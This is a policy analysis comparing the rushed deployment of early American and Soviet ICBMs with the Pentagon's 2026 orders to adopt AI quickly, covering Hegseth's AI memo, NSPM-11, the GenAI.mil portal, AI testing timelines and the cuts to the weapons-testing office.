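The Air Force most clearly chose speed over caution with Thor, a shorter-range missile it was preparing to send to Britain. Only six of Thor's first 18 development flights fully succeeded, and most of the failures came from faulty turbopumps, which feed fuel to the engine. By spring 1958 the manufacturer had a better design. Schriever could have stopped to modify the existing engines, but he kept flying them to meet a deployment deadline and gather data on the guidance system and nose cone. Spires calls stopping to modify them "the safer route". The first Thor reached England that September.

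### The cost in the United States

Atlas was unreliable throughout its service. Spires attributes much of this to the missile's complexity (it had more than 40,000 parts) and to a dangerous fuelling procedure. Crews could not load the propellants fast enough to launch within the 15 minutes that Strategic Air Command required.

The last version, the Atlas F, stood upright in an underground silo. Explosions during practice fuelling destroyed four of these silos between June 1963 and May 1964, three at Walker Air Force Base in New Mexico and one at Altus in Oklahoma. Explosions had also wrecked a silo for Titan I, the other early American ICBM, in 1960 and damaged a Titan I launch complex in 1962. The Air Force had already planned to retire these missiles, and the explosions helped persuade Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to do it sooner. The last Atlas came off alert in April 1965, less than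 two and a half years after the last squadron had become operational.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to haste. Liquid oxygen and kerosene are dangerous in a silo even without a rush, and the four Atlas silos exploded after the rush to deploy was over. The worst American accident came later, in August 1965, when a fire killed 53 workers who were modifying a silo for Titan II, a newer missile with fuel that could be stored. But concurrency meant settling the design of the bases early. The Air Force began building the first Atlas F silo in November 1959, 21 months before an Atlas F first flew successfully, and by then it would have been expensive to change the way crews fuelled the missile. I'd guess that haste made the accidents more likely but wasn't the main cause.

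### The R-16 explosion

The Soviet Union had a far deadlier accident while testing the R-7's successor, the R-16. On 24 October 1960 the first R-16 prepared for flight exploded on its launch pad at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. The explosion killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, but Moscow Radio announced the next day that he had died in an air crash.

The CIA worked out what had happened only gradually. Its analysts found that an unusual number of aircraft had flown to Tyuratam starting on 25 October, and that the range then stood idle for three months. Informants later spoke of hundreds of officials and staff killed or injured. Published counts of the dead alone range from several dozen to well over a hundred.

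Parkinson and Potter mention only a malfunction, but histories of the Soviet programme generally blame haste. Crews worked on the missile while it was full of fuel, although normal practice was to drain it first. They were under pressure to launch before 7 November, the anniversary of the October Revolution.

The anniversary explains the hurry in that fortnight better than American missiles do. The rivalry made the R-16 urgent, because the R-7 was a poor weapon and the United States already had Atlas on alert. Without the rivalry, a launch might still have been timed for the holiday, but probably not of this missile in that year. The accident happened during a test rather than a deployment, but it shows a safeguard being set aside to meet a date.

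### What the rivalry explains

American officials gave the Soviet Union as their reason well before Sputnik. In September 1955 President Eisenhower gave Atlas "the highest priority above all others", after a panel of scientists had warned him about surprise attack. Concurrency also dates from those years. In March 1957, seven months before Sputnik, the Air Force was planning to have its first ICBMs operational from March 1959. It missed that date by six months, so the panic after Sputnik did not bring the first Atlas into service earlier than planned.

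Eisenhower had been restraining defence spending since 1956, but he lifted the limits on missiles after Sputnik. The planned Atlas force grew from four squadrons in October 1957 to nine the following April and eventually to 13. Without Sputnik, the budget limits might well have delayed the programme, but the decision to deploy the missile while it was still being developed came from the longer rivalry with the Soviet Union, not from the missile gap.

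Other causes contributed to the race. Tests of hydrogen bombs showed that a warhead of only 1,500 pounds could have an enormous yield, so Atlas could be smaller and less accurate than engineers had thought, which would have made an ICBM attractive to any nuclear power. Competition between the services added duplicate programmes, and in November 1957 the Pentagon ordered both the Air Force's Thor and the Army's very similar Jupiter into production. Claims of a missile gap were also useful to senators who wanted to attack Eisenhower's defence policy, among them John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) concedes that the agencies "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force, but says their estimates contributed to the crisis without causing it.

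The build-up continued after the missile gap ended in September 1961. The Air Force finished deploying Atlas in December 1962, and in November 1964 McNamara fixed the force of solid-fuel Minuteman missiles at 1,000. This is a rough test of how much the fear of being behind mattered, since a build-up driven by that fear should have slowed. A military programme with contracts, bases and political support can evidently continue after the estimate that justified it is abandoned. This is also a problem for the simplest racing models, in which a leader that learns how far ahead it is can be more cautious.

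Some safeguards grew stronger during the race. From November 1960 to August 1961 the Air Force ran a corrective programme for Atlas called Golden Ram. According to the San Diego Air and Space Museum's *Operational Readiness Brief Deployment Then Stand Down*, Schriever would not accept the programme as complete until five launches in a row had succeeded, the last two by military crews without the manufacturer's help. When the United States handed Thor missiles to Britain and Jupiters to Turkey, it kept the warheads in American custody. It also moved its ICBMs from exposed sites above ground into hardened silos, which eased the pressure to launch them early because they could now survive an attack. Military self-interest explains much of this, since an unreliable or easily destroyed missile is a poor deterrent.

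The race came close to ending in war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Four Atlas F squadrons, including the squadron at Altus that later lost a silo, each put all 12 of their missiles on alert for the first time. Studies of many past disputes have often found that disputes between states in an arms race are more likely to end in war, but researchers disagree about whether the race is a cause or only a sign of existing hostility.

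### Comparing missiles with AI

The most useful parallel with AI is the misjudged missile gap. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. A year later his successor said there was no gap, because the agencies were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. The American lead in AI similarly looks different when measured in percentages than in months, and the people who choose the measure may again have a stake in the answer. In 1960 the United States also acted as if it were behind when it was ahead, and either country could make the same mistake about AI.

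Concurrency, the practice of fielding a system while it is still being developed, also applies to AI. An armed force practises it when it issues an AI system to its units while engineers are still finding faults, even if it uses another name for the practice.

The parallel with the missile race is weaker when it comes to information about the rival's capabilities. Satellites settled the argument about missiles because launchers are large and stay in one place, which is not true of AI models. However, outsiders can download and test China's open-weight models, which the CIA could not do with the Soviet R-7 missile, but they can't see how well the Chinese military uses them.

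The missile industry also depended more on government than the AI industry does. By 1957 Atlas employed 70,000 people at 17 major contractors and as many as 200 subcontractors. They were building it to a government order, and Eisenhower could slow the work by cutting a budget. AI companies develop their models mainly for commercial customers, so a budget cut would slow them much less. A government could still decide how carefully its own forces tested the AI they bought.

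Software also changes much faster than missiles. The Air Force needed years to replace Atlas, and it could not easily correct a mistake in a silo's design once the concrete was poured. A developer can correct a fault in a model within days and send the correction to every user. But each update can bring new faults, and a model that changes every month may never have a single version tested as often as a missile that made 49 test flights. A model's faults may also be harder to notice. An Atlas that failed in a test often blew up in front of its engineers, while a wrong answer from a model can pass for a right one until somebody checks it.

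## The Pentagon's 2026 orders to adopt AI faster

The Pentagon's current AI policy resembles concurrency because it has units start using systems that developers are still changing. The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, set out the policy in a six-page memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. He told every part of the department to become "AI-first". In June President Trump gave similar orders to the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national security bureaucracy.

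### The January memo

Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". He judged slowness a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", but offered no evidence for this. It is unclear what he meant by alignment, which AI researchers use for whether a system does what its makers intend and officials use for whether the offices concerned agree. Elsewhere in the memo he used it in something like the officials' sense, so he may only have been telling staff to stop waiting for one another. But much of a safety review is waiting for another office to check something, so either meaning could have a similar effect in practice.

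Hegseth's most specific demand was that the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads AI adoption across the department, set up a schedule with vendors that would let it deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. The office must be able to deploy models that quickly, but it isn't forbidden from deploying them later. Hegseth also made deployment within 30 days a primary criterion for buying models, so a company that can't meet that deadline may lose business.

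Hegseth also listed what he called blockers, including test and evaluation, certification, contracting, and the authorisations that software needs before it can run on a military network. He wanted staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A new Barrier Removal Board, under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The board cannot waive realistic testing of major weapons, because Congress requires it by law. But the Pentagon itself wrote many of the rules for AI, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and the memo's wording would allow the board to waive those. The memo does not show that the board has removed any particular safeguard, and a list of its waivers would be much better evidence.

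Hegseth also chose seven "pace-setting projects" to show how fast the department could work.

| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Pair elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Speed up AI-based simulation |
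| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace fixed deterrence postures with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Offices | Give commercial AI models to all three million staff, at every level of secrecy |
| Enterprise Agents | Offices | Work out how to build and deploy agents for office work |

Each project has one accountable leader, who reports progress every month. Its first demonstration with future users was due within six months, by 9 July. Every military department, combatant command and agency also had to name at least three projects of its own to follow these.

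The CDAO must track how quickly the seven projects deploy and update their systems, how much people use AI systems, and what those systems contribute to missions. Hegseth wanted future funding to depend mainly on usage and mission impact. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

None of these metrics counts errors. A serious failure might show up under mission impact, but a model that makes unnoticed errors five percent of the time could still score well on speed and usage. Managers who want to keep their budgets therefore have much more reason to deploy early and get many people to log in than to look for faults.

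### Whom the race is against

Hegseth called the contest a race several times, and once an "AI arms race", but he referred only to "adversaries" and "the enemy" and never named China. Trump's June memorandum is no more specific. Pentagon officials have used similar language since. In *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), an unnamed official said the department was "moving at wartime speed" to deploy capabilities faster than its adversaries could adapt. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". The word "unilateral" suggests that the officer had a rival in mind.

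Officials elsewhere in government, including Treasury Secretary Bessent, name China openly, and it is almost certainly the main rival Hegseth meant too. But nothing in the unclassified memo is a response to a particular Chinese system or deployment, so it is hard to trace any of its provisions to something China did.

The memo's timetable is tied much more closely to American companies than to the Chinese military, because the 30-day clock starts when a company releases a model. Hegseth wrote that innovation in America's private sector was fuelling the race, and he thought the United States was already ahead.

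Some provisions come from domestic politics and have very little to do with competition with China. Hegseth banned models with "ideological 'tuning'" and ordered benchmarks for objectivity. In October the department followed up with guidance for its buyers on Trump's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" directives (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

Rivalry with China probably explains why the Pentagon weakened its checks better than it explains why the Pentagon adopted AI. Without a Chinese rival, the Pentagon would probably still have bought chatbots for its offices, as large organisations everywhere have done. It seems less likely to have told staff to judge risks as if they were at war, or to have set up a board to waive its own rules on those grounds.

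### The June memorandum

Trump extended the policy with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. It replaced a memorandum known as NSM-25, which the Biden administration had issued in October 2024, as Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) notes. NSPM-11 has four pillars:

- **Adoption.** Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".
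- **Adaptation.** They should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own where commercial products do not meet security or mission needs.
- **Assurance.** They must test their systems and make sure these are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. No company may keep the ability to disable a system, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval.
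- **Accountability.** Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for how their organisations use AI, and they may not use it for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

Commentators disagree about how much has changed. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says the memorandum pays only "lip service" to civil liberties. Two former officials view it more favourably in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of separate assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Vinh Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. He also notes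 that it brings testing inside the national security agencies, whereas Biden's framework relied on voluntary tests at a civilian standards body. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, sees "more continuity than change".

The two former officials have the better case on the wording. The January memo treats testing mainly as an obstacle, while NSPM-11 requires it and defines what a system must achieve. Horowitz himself doubts whether this White House will carry out what it wrote, which readers can check against the deadlines.

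Within 90 days, by 3 September, officials had to produce a policy for governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and a plan for computing capacity that included an AI test range. A revision of Directive 3000.09 was also due then. Within 120 days, by 3 October, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to write a joint strategy for managing AI risks, submit standard methods for testing AI, and change their buying procedures so they could adopt new models quickly. Hegseth had asked for 30-day deployment almost nine months before the testing methods were due.

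By early December 2026 there was little public sign of the testing methods, the risk strategy or the governance policy. The agencies may still have met their deadlines, because they only had to submit the testing methods to two White House officials for review before any publication, and parts may be classified.

### GenAI.mil and its users

The clearest result of the push is GenAI.mil, an online portal that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only model, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). In his memo a month later, Hegseth made the portal one of the seven projects and promised to extend it.

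Before the portal opened, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. Michael blamed the low number on unclear rules and the lack of an obvious place to go for it, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The portal passed a million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By September it had 1.7 million, out of roughly three million staff.

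It is less clear how many people use it regularly. Michael claimed in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". In September his deputy James Mazol said that 1.7 million had used the portal and about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). At almost the same time, Graham reported an official's figure of more than two million users in a single week. The two officials' totals cannot both be right unless they were counting different things. Mazol's half million is probably the most useful figure, because he had an incentive to give a higher one.

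A Pentagon official said earlier in the year that staff had also used the portal to create 100,000 agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps. In June the Department of War put the number at "hundreds of thousands". These totals do not show how many agents are still in use. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in September that the department was reconsidering how it fits agents into its work. He also worried that it lacked the computing power to put AI into everything.

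Staff mostly use the portal for office work such as planning, logistics and administration, on a network for sensitive but unclassified information. Both OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want OpenAI's models used for combat. A wrong answer can still do damage, particularly if it ends up in a supply plan, but somebody usually has time to catch it. Mistakes will matter more when the department extends frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks, as Mazol said it would.

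GenAI.mil also gives a rough idea of how the orders work in practice. OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) on 9 February that ChatGPT would join the portal. In June one of its officials still expected a launch in early July, but ChatGPT only became available on 31 August, nearly seven months after the announcement. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was added the same day, although the Pentagon had signed an agreement for it around December. Claude was still not on the portal because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

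The delay suggests that the security checks stayed in place despite pressure from senior leaders, at least for models new to the portal. It doesn't prove that the 30-day target has failed, because ChatGPT and Grok were the first models from new vendors, and an update to a model already on the portal should go faster.

### Money and missed demonstrations

It is hard to say how much the Pentagon spends on AI apart from drones. Hegseth's memo gives no total. In it, he refers to existing programmes across the services, money from the One Big Beautiful Bill (the 2025 tax and spending law) and a reserve of withheld funds, and promises "substantial resources" for computing. Anthropic's $200 million contract gives an idea of what one supplier's models cost, but not of total spending. The test range and new computing facilities in NSPM-11 depend on money that Congress has yet to provide, whereas Hegseth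 could speed up adoption with funds he already had.

The seven projects had until July to hold their first demonstrations. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, August 2026) reports that the department missed this deadline and said nothing about the projects' status. That account is incomplete for at least GenAI.mil, which more than a million people were already using. DefenseScoop had also reported earlier in the year that the department planned a June event called "Crucible" for Swarm Forge, its drone swarm project. But the department was keen to publicise its user numbers, so its silence about the other projects suggests that they may not have gone well.

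Kane and Chaudhry found a similar problem with testing. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress authorised a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI and a subcommittee to settle who is accountable for AI. They wrote that by August the deadlines for all three had passed and none existed. Chaudhry is not neutral, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. But both he and Kane want the military to adopt AI widely, and they approve of the Pentagon removing old barriers.

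### Why 30 days is short for an evaluation

Even if the Pentagon wants to use a new model within 30 days of its release, the model can't go straight onto a military network. The Defense Information Systems Agency first has to build a separate environment for it, with its own computing power, user accounts and data. The National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get into that environment, or the model could get out of it. A former official who took part in such tests told Nextgov that the process was "arduous".

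The software then needs an authority to operate, a formal decision that it is safe enough for the network that hosts it. Getting one can take 12 to 18 months, and Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported less than six months. The review covers one fixed configuration, so a new version of the model may make the review obsolete before it ends. Hegseth's remedy is reciprocity, in which one office accepts another's approval, but the second office often repeats the whole review.

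A model that is safe for the network may still be bad at the job. Testing for this is difficult because a frontier model has thousands of possible uses, while an older military program typically had one. A model that summarises reports well may be unable to identify a vehicle. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions, and invented details about things that do not exist up to 94 percent of the time. These figures date from 2025, and current models may well do better, but a commander would still need to know the error rate for the specific task. Measuring it requires a separate test for each important use, preferably with classified data and human analysts for comparison.

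Testers also have to find out how people behave when they use the model. Operators tend to defer to output that sounds confident, especially when short of time. In 2003 American Patriot air defence batteries, working largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had no means of questioning the system's output. Decades of testing had not prevented these shootdowns, even though Patriot had a single narrow purpose.

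The next model may be released before testers finish evaluating the current one. In May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors approved for its most secret networks from one to eight. If each released a new model every three months, testers would have to evaluate 32 a year, or about one every 11 days. With 30 days for each, they would have two or three evaluations in progress at any time.

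The department has few people to do this work, and a new engineer can wait most of a year for a security clearance. Hegseth cut the independent weapons-testing office roughly in half in 2025. The CDAO's Responsible AI Office began building clearer test procedures in spring 2026 but then lost staff. As a result, the department relies on benchmarks from vendors, who have an interest in the results.

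If the work takes longer than 30 days, the department can miss the date, test less, trust the vendor, or put the model into use and test it afterwards. Only missing the date keeps the evaluation intact, and the January memo gives managers a reason to avoid that. The other three options fit the definition of risky deployment. Kane and Chaudhry give good reason to expect trouble, but their examples of harm come from older or foreign systems, and none involves a model that the Pentagon rushed into use under the January memo.

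The one-month limit for deploying new models appears only in Hegseth's memo, so the claim that NSPM-11 requires agencies to meet it is overstated.

Their own proposal would keep much of the speed by making provisional security approval the default for models that change often, with continuous monitoring afterwards. An independent test of what the model can do would stay compulsory. Varying the deadline by use, which neither memo does, would be a further improvement. Thirty days may be plenty for a chatbot that fills in travel forms, especially if the new version is more accurate than the old one, but it is very little for software that helps choose targets.

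### The case for moving faster

Some experts on military AI think the greater danger is that the Pentagon adopts it too slowly. Radha Plumb, a former head of the CDAO, and Horowitz made this argument in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025), written for the Council on Foreign Relations five months before Hegseth's memo. They complained that the Pentagon ran promising pilots but failed to expand them. They thought the race between the American and Chinese militaries was about adoption and China was speeding up.

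They called the choice between speed and responsible use a "false dichotomy". The Pentagon already had rules on human oversight and accountability, which the Trump administration had accepted. They argued that officials who delayed projects out of concern about military AI misunderstood how well those rules worked. They also saw drawbacks in moving slowly, since they expected AI to cut the time needed to draft a contract from weeks to hours. They warned that a shrinking workforce without new tools could leave the department worse off than before.

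Plumb and Horowitz's best example is CJADC2, a programme to link the military's command centres. Operators worked directly with engineers and senior leaders, and had a basic working version after 18 months and a global deployment six months later. This is a strong example of moving quickly without being careless, but it took two years, and much of its success came from users and developers solving problems together. It supports fast adoption in general much better than it supports a 30-day limit. Plumb and Horowitz had also helped to run the system they were defending. They were writing before the Responsible AI Office lost staff in 2026, and rules can only make fast adoption safe if enough people remain to apply them.

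One later order partly supports them. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that an instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software" came into force on 8 September. It directs the department to use AI to write software faster, but developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and put it through the same reviews and security tests as human-written code. A human must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. Before deploying a system that contains AI, its owners must set requirements for the particular use and verify that the system meets them. They must then keep monitoring it.

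The Pentagon added this safeguard during what it calls a race, which counts against the idea that racing only removes safeguards. It also makes someone responsible for errors and requires them to keep looking for them, two things missing from Hegseth's metrics. Whether it works will depend partly on the Barrier Removal Board. Because the instruction is departmental policy, the board can waive its checks where no statute requires them.

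## The cut to the Pentagon's weapons-testing office

The law requires realistic testing for major weapons. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is responsible for checking that the tests are realistic and that the results reach Congress. In May 2025, more than seven months before his AI memo, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the director's office.

### What the office does

Weapons go through two main kinds of test. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specifications, such as the range at which a radar must detect an aircraft. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in conditions close to combat. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon suits "typical military users". A radar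 that passes developmental testing could still fail operational testing because a tired crew misreads its display.

The armed services run operational tests, but they usually want the weapon they are testing. A programme manager whose budget and career depend on the weapon has little reason to look for faults. DOT&E doesn't buy or sell weapons, and the law makes its director and staff independent of the officials who buy them. The office reviews test plans, can send observers to any operational test and has access to all the records. The director, a civilian nominated by the president, can take concerns straight to the defence secretary and must report to Congress every year.

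Under *10 U.S.C. § 4171* (Counsel Stack), a major weapon can't go beyond its first small production runs until initial operational testing is complete. The thresholds for mandatory oversight are $525 million for research and development, in 2020 dollars, or $3 billion for procurement, according to Albon's *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025). The testing office's director can also add smaller programmes.

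Congress created the office in 1983 after several scandals over poorly tested weapons. The M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had done badly in tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the office, according to a letter released by the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026). Army officials later allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). In 1986 Congress began to require live-fire testing, which examines whether vehicles and crews survive being hit, and in 1994 it made the office's director responsible for monitoring those tests.

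### The memo of May 2025

Hegseth ordered the cut in a memo dated 27 May, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). The office was to keep 30 civilians, including at most one member of the Senior Executive Service (the top grade of career officials), and 15 military staff. Within seven days, the other civilians would get dismissal notices and contractor support would end. Carroll Quade, who had overseen testing for the Navy, took over as acting director.

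Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that wasted resources and made it harder to deploy the best systems "rapidly and effectively". He expected to save more than $300 million a year. He did not mention China or AI.

Salaries can account for only a small part of that saving. Even at $300,000 each, cutting 100 posts would save $30 million. Most of the rest would have to come from contractors and other spending. The contractors included the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that helped the office and managed its test data. Warren and her fellow Democrat Donald Norcross wrote that the Pentagon had not justified the reorganisation by May 2026.

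### Fewer people and a shorter list

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published its findings in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) on 30 June. It counted authorised civilian posts at three dates:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
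| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Other sources give different figures for the office's size before the cut. GAO's briefing slides listed 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A defence official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 people, including military staff. Hegseth cut the office by half, two thirds or three quarters, depending on the baseline. The table is the best guide to what happened afterwards. It shows that about half the posts had survived the cut or been restored by January. Ten of the 15 restored posts went to space and cyber, while the land staff still had only about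 a quarter of its former posts.

Lower-grade staff also took over the deputy directors' roles on top of their existing jobs. The deputy directors had ranked roughly with two-star generals, which helps when a tester has to tell a general that a weapon doesn't work. For about two months the office also had trouble accessing its test data, because the Pentagon had stopped the contract with the centre that managed the data.

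The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) lists the reasons GAO gave: some programmes had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Programmes finish, merge and end every year, but the list had not shrunk like this before, so a good part of the fall probably came from the office's own decisions. The reasons alone don't show how many of those decisions were due to a lack of staff.

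*Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that opposes the cuts, reports a fall from 251 programmes to 152, counting only those whose operational testing the office oversees. One of the programmes removed includes the XM7, the Army's new rifle. The failures of an earlier Army rifle helped lead to the office's creation.

Even with the shorter list, the remaining staff have more to do. There were about three programmes per civilian post before the cut, nearly six in June 2025 if the shorter list already applied, and just under four in January 2026. These figures leave out the lost contractors, so the real increase is probably larger. The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They named electronic warfare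 as a gap.

### Fast-track programmes

The Pentagon buys a growing number of weapons through the "middle tier of acquisition", a route that skips some of the usual steps so that prototypes reach units sooner. In fiscal 2024 the testing office received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110.

The cut may not be the main reason for that low share. Fast-track programmes fall outside the office's formal mandate, and its coverage may have been thin before 2025 as well. But a director who wants to take on such a programme needs staff to assign to it. Action officers worried that the services could use the fast-track route to avoid operational and live-fire tests otherwise required by law. GAO reported this as a concern, not as a finding that a service had done it.

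### Testing of AI-enabled systems

It is unclear how many of the programmes that left the list contain AI. The most direct evidence of the cut's effect on AI testing is that the office abolished its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, an obvious place to work out how to test AI. Some of that work may have moved elsewhere, perhaps to the cyber staff, who recovered nearly all their posts.

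Quade wrote in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that test ranges, policies and staff had to keep pace with autonomy, AI and other technologies. He also thought the spread of AI made it more important to measure how operators cope, including their workload and frustration. Often the only way to know is to survey them, and a badly designed survey can miss the problem. This work takes specialists, and the office had about half as many civilian posts as before the cut.

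Even at full strength, the office would not have reviewed many AI purchases. Anthropic's $200 million contract was far below the cost thresholds, and a chatbot for office work isn't a weapon. AI inside a fighter or a missile-defence network is more likely to get an independent review, because the larger programme qualifies. A small AI tool for planning strikes might not get one, especially if a service buys it as a fast-track prototype. That gap comes from how Congress wrote the law, and the cut makes it harder for the director to review such tools voluntarily.

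### The Pentagon's defence

The Pentagon said in 2025 the reorganisation would remove "redundancy in the defense acquisition system", according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. Quade maintains the office has kept its independence and still does everything the law requires. He wants contractors, developmental testers and operational testers to plan their work together to find faults while they are still cheap to fix.

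There is a good case for some of the reorganisation, which GAO found had streamlined some processes. GAO had also criticised the Pentagon's testing policies in December 2025 and made 13 recommendations, including that programmes involve testers earlier and test in repeated rounds. GAO recorded that the Pentagon accepted seven fully and five in part, and rejected one. But involving testers earlier takes more of their time, and Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the department had not yet addressed any of the 13.

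A weakness of Quade's plan is that it would draw on contractors' own tests and on data from early versions already in military use. Both can be informative, but using contractors' tests gives a manufacturer's results more weight in a judgement that Congress wanted to be independent. Relying on data from early versions in use resembles the concurrency of the Atlas years.

Hegseth defended the wider approach in November 2025, when he announced an overhaul of weapons buying. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. The idea is that troops are safer if they get a new weapon early, even if more programmes fail. This makes sense when the risk is wasted money, but the troops bear the risk of any fault that nobody has found.

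### How much rivalry with China explains

Hegseth justified the cut mainly on grounds of cost and duplication. He also wanted to deploy systems rapidly, but he didn't name a rival that the United States had to outpace.

Domestic causes fit the evidence better. The Pentagon acknowledged to Warren in August 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, which was cutting staff across the government, had taken part in the internal review. Several anonymous sources told Albon that the testers' decision to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's planned $175 billion missile shield, finally provoked the cut. They also described long-standing tensions between the office and the military services. These sources may have had their own grievances, but the tensions are well documented. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* describes numerous attempts to weaken or abolish the office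 since its creation, and cites a 1988 GAO report on the quality of its work.

China may still have mattered indirectly. A defence secretary who thinks a rival is catching up has more reason to see testers as an obstacle, and by November Hegseth was calling speed "our organizing principle". Without concern about China, the office might have lost fewer people, but it would probably have lost many anyway, so rivalry seems to explain at most a small part of the cut.

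Concern about foreign adversaries is much clearer in a later decision. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to POGO. Defense News reported that an official had told Federal News Network that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. AI does make it easier to search thousands of pages for patterns, but the reports had been public for years, so any serious adversary could already have copies. POGO has also put its own archive online. Withholding future reports would protect more, but the law requires the director to give Congress an unrestricted version. POGO had complained about access to the reports in 2018 and 2022, so the pressure for secrecy predates the argument about AI.

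### Failures in the field

Nobody has shown that the cut led to soldiers receiving a faulty weapon. Action officers told GAO that the cut had raised the risk of weapons arriving with "undocumented operational shortfalls", meaning faults that no tester had recorded. These officers have an interest in getting their colleagues back, but the staff numbers and the loss of data access do not depend on their opinion.

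The lack of a known failure is weak reassurance, because a weapon can take years to get from testing to combat and the office that would normally record its faults has shrunk. The XM7 rifle may count as a risky deployment, because the office stopped overseeing its operational testing, but no equally clear example involving an AI-enabled system has emerged yet.

### What Congress has done since

Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The defence secretary must now request enough money for the office to do its job and fund its contracts with outside research centres. The act also requires the director to ensure that testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. A secretary who prioritises speed could use that clause against a director who wants a longer test.

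Lawmakers have had less success getting explanations. They gave the office 60 days from the passage of the 2026 spending law to report how the reorganisation had affected testing, but it had not done so by May. In August Warren and Norcross sent Hegseth 26 questions, including what analysis the promised savings were based on and who had helped choose the programmes to remove.

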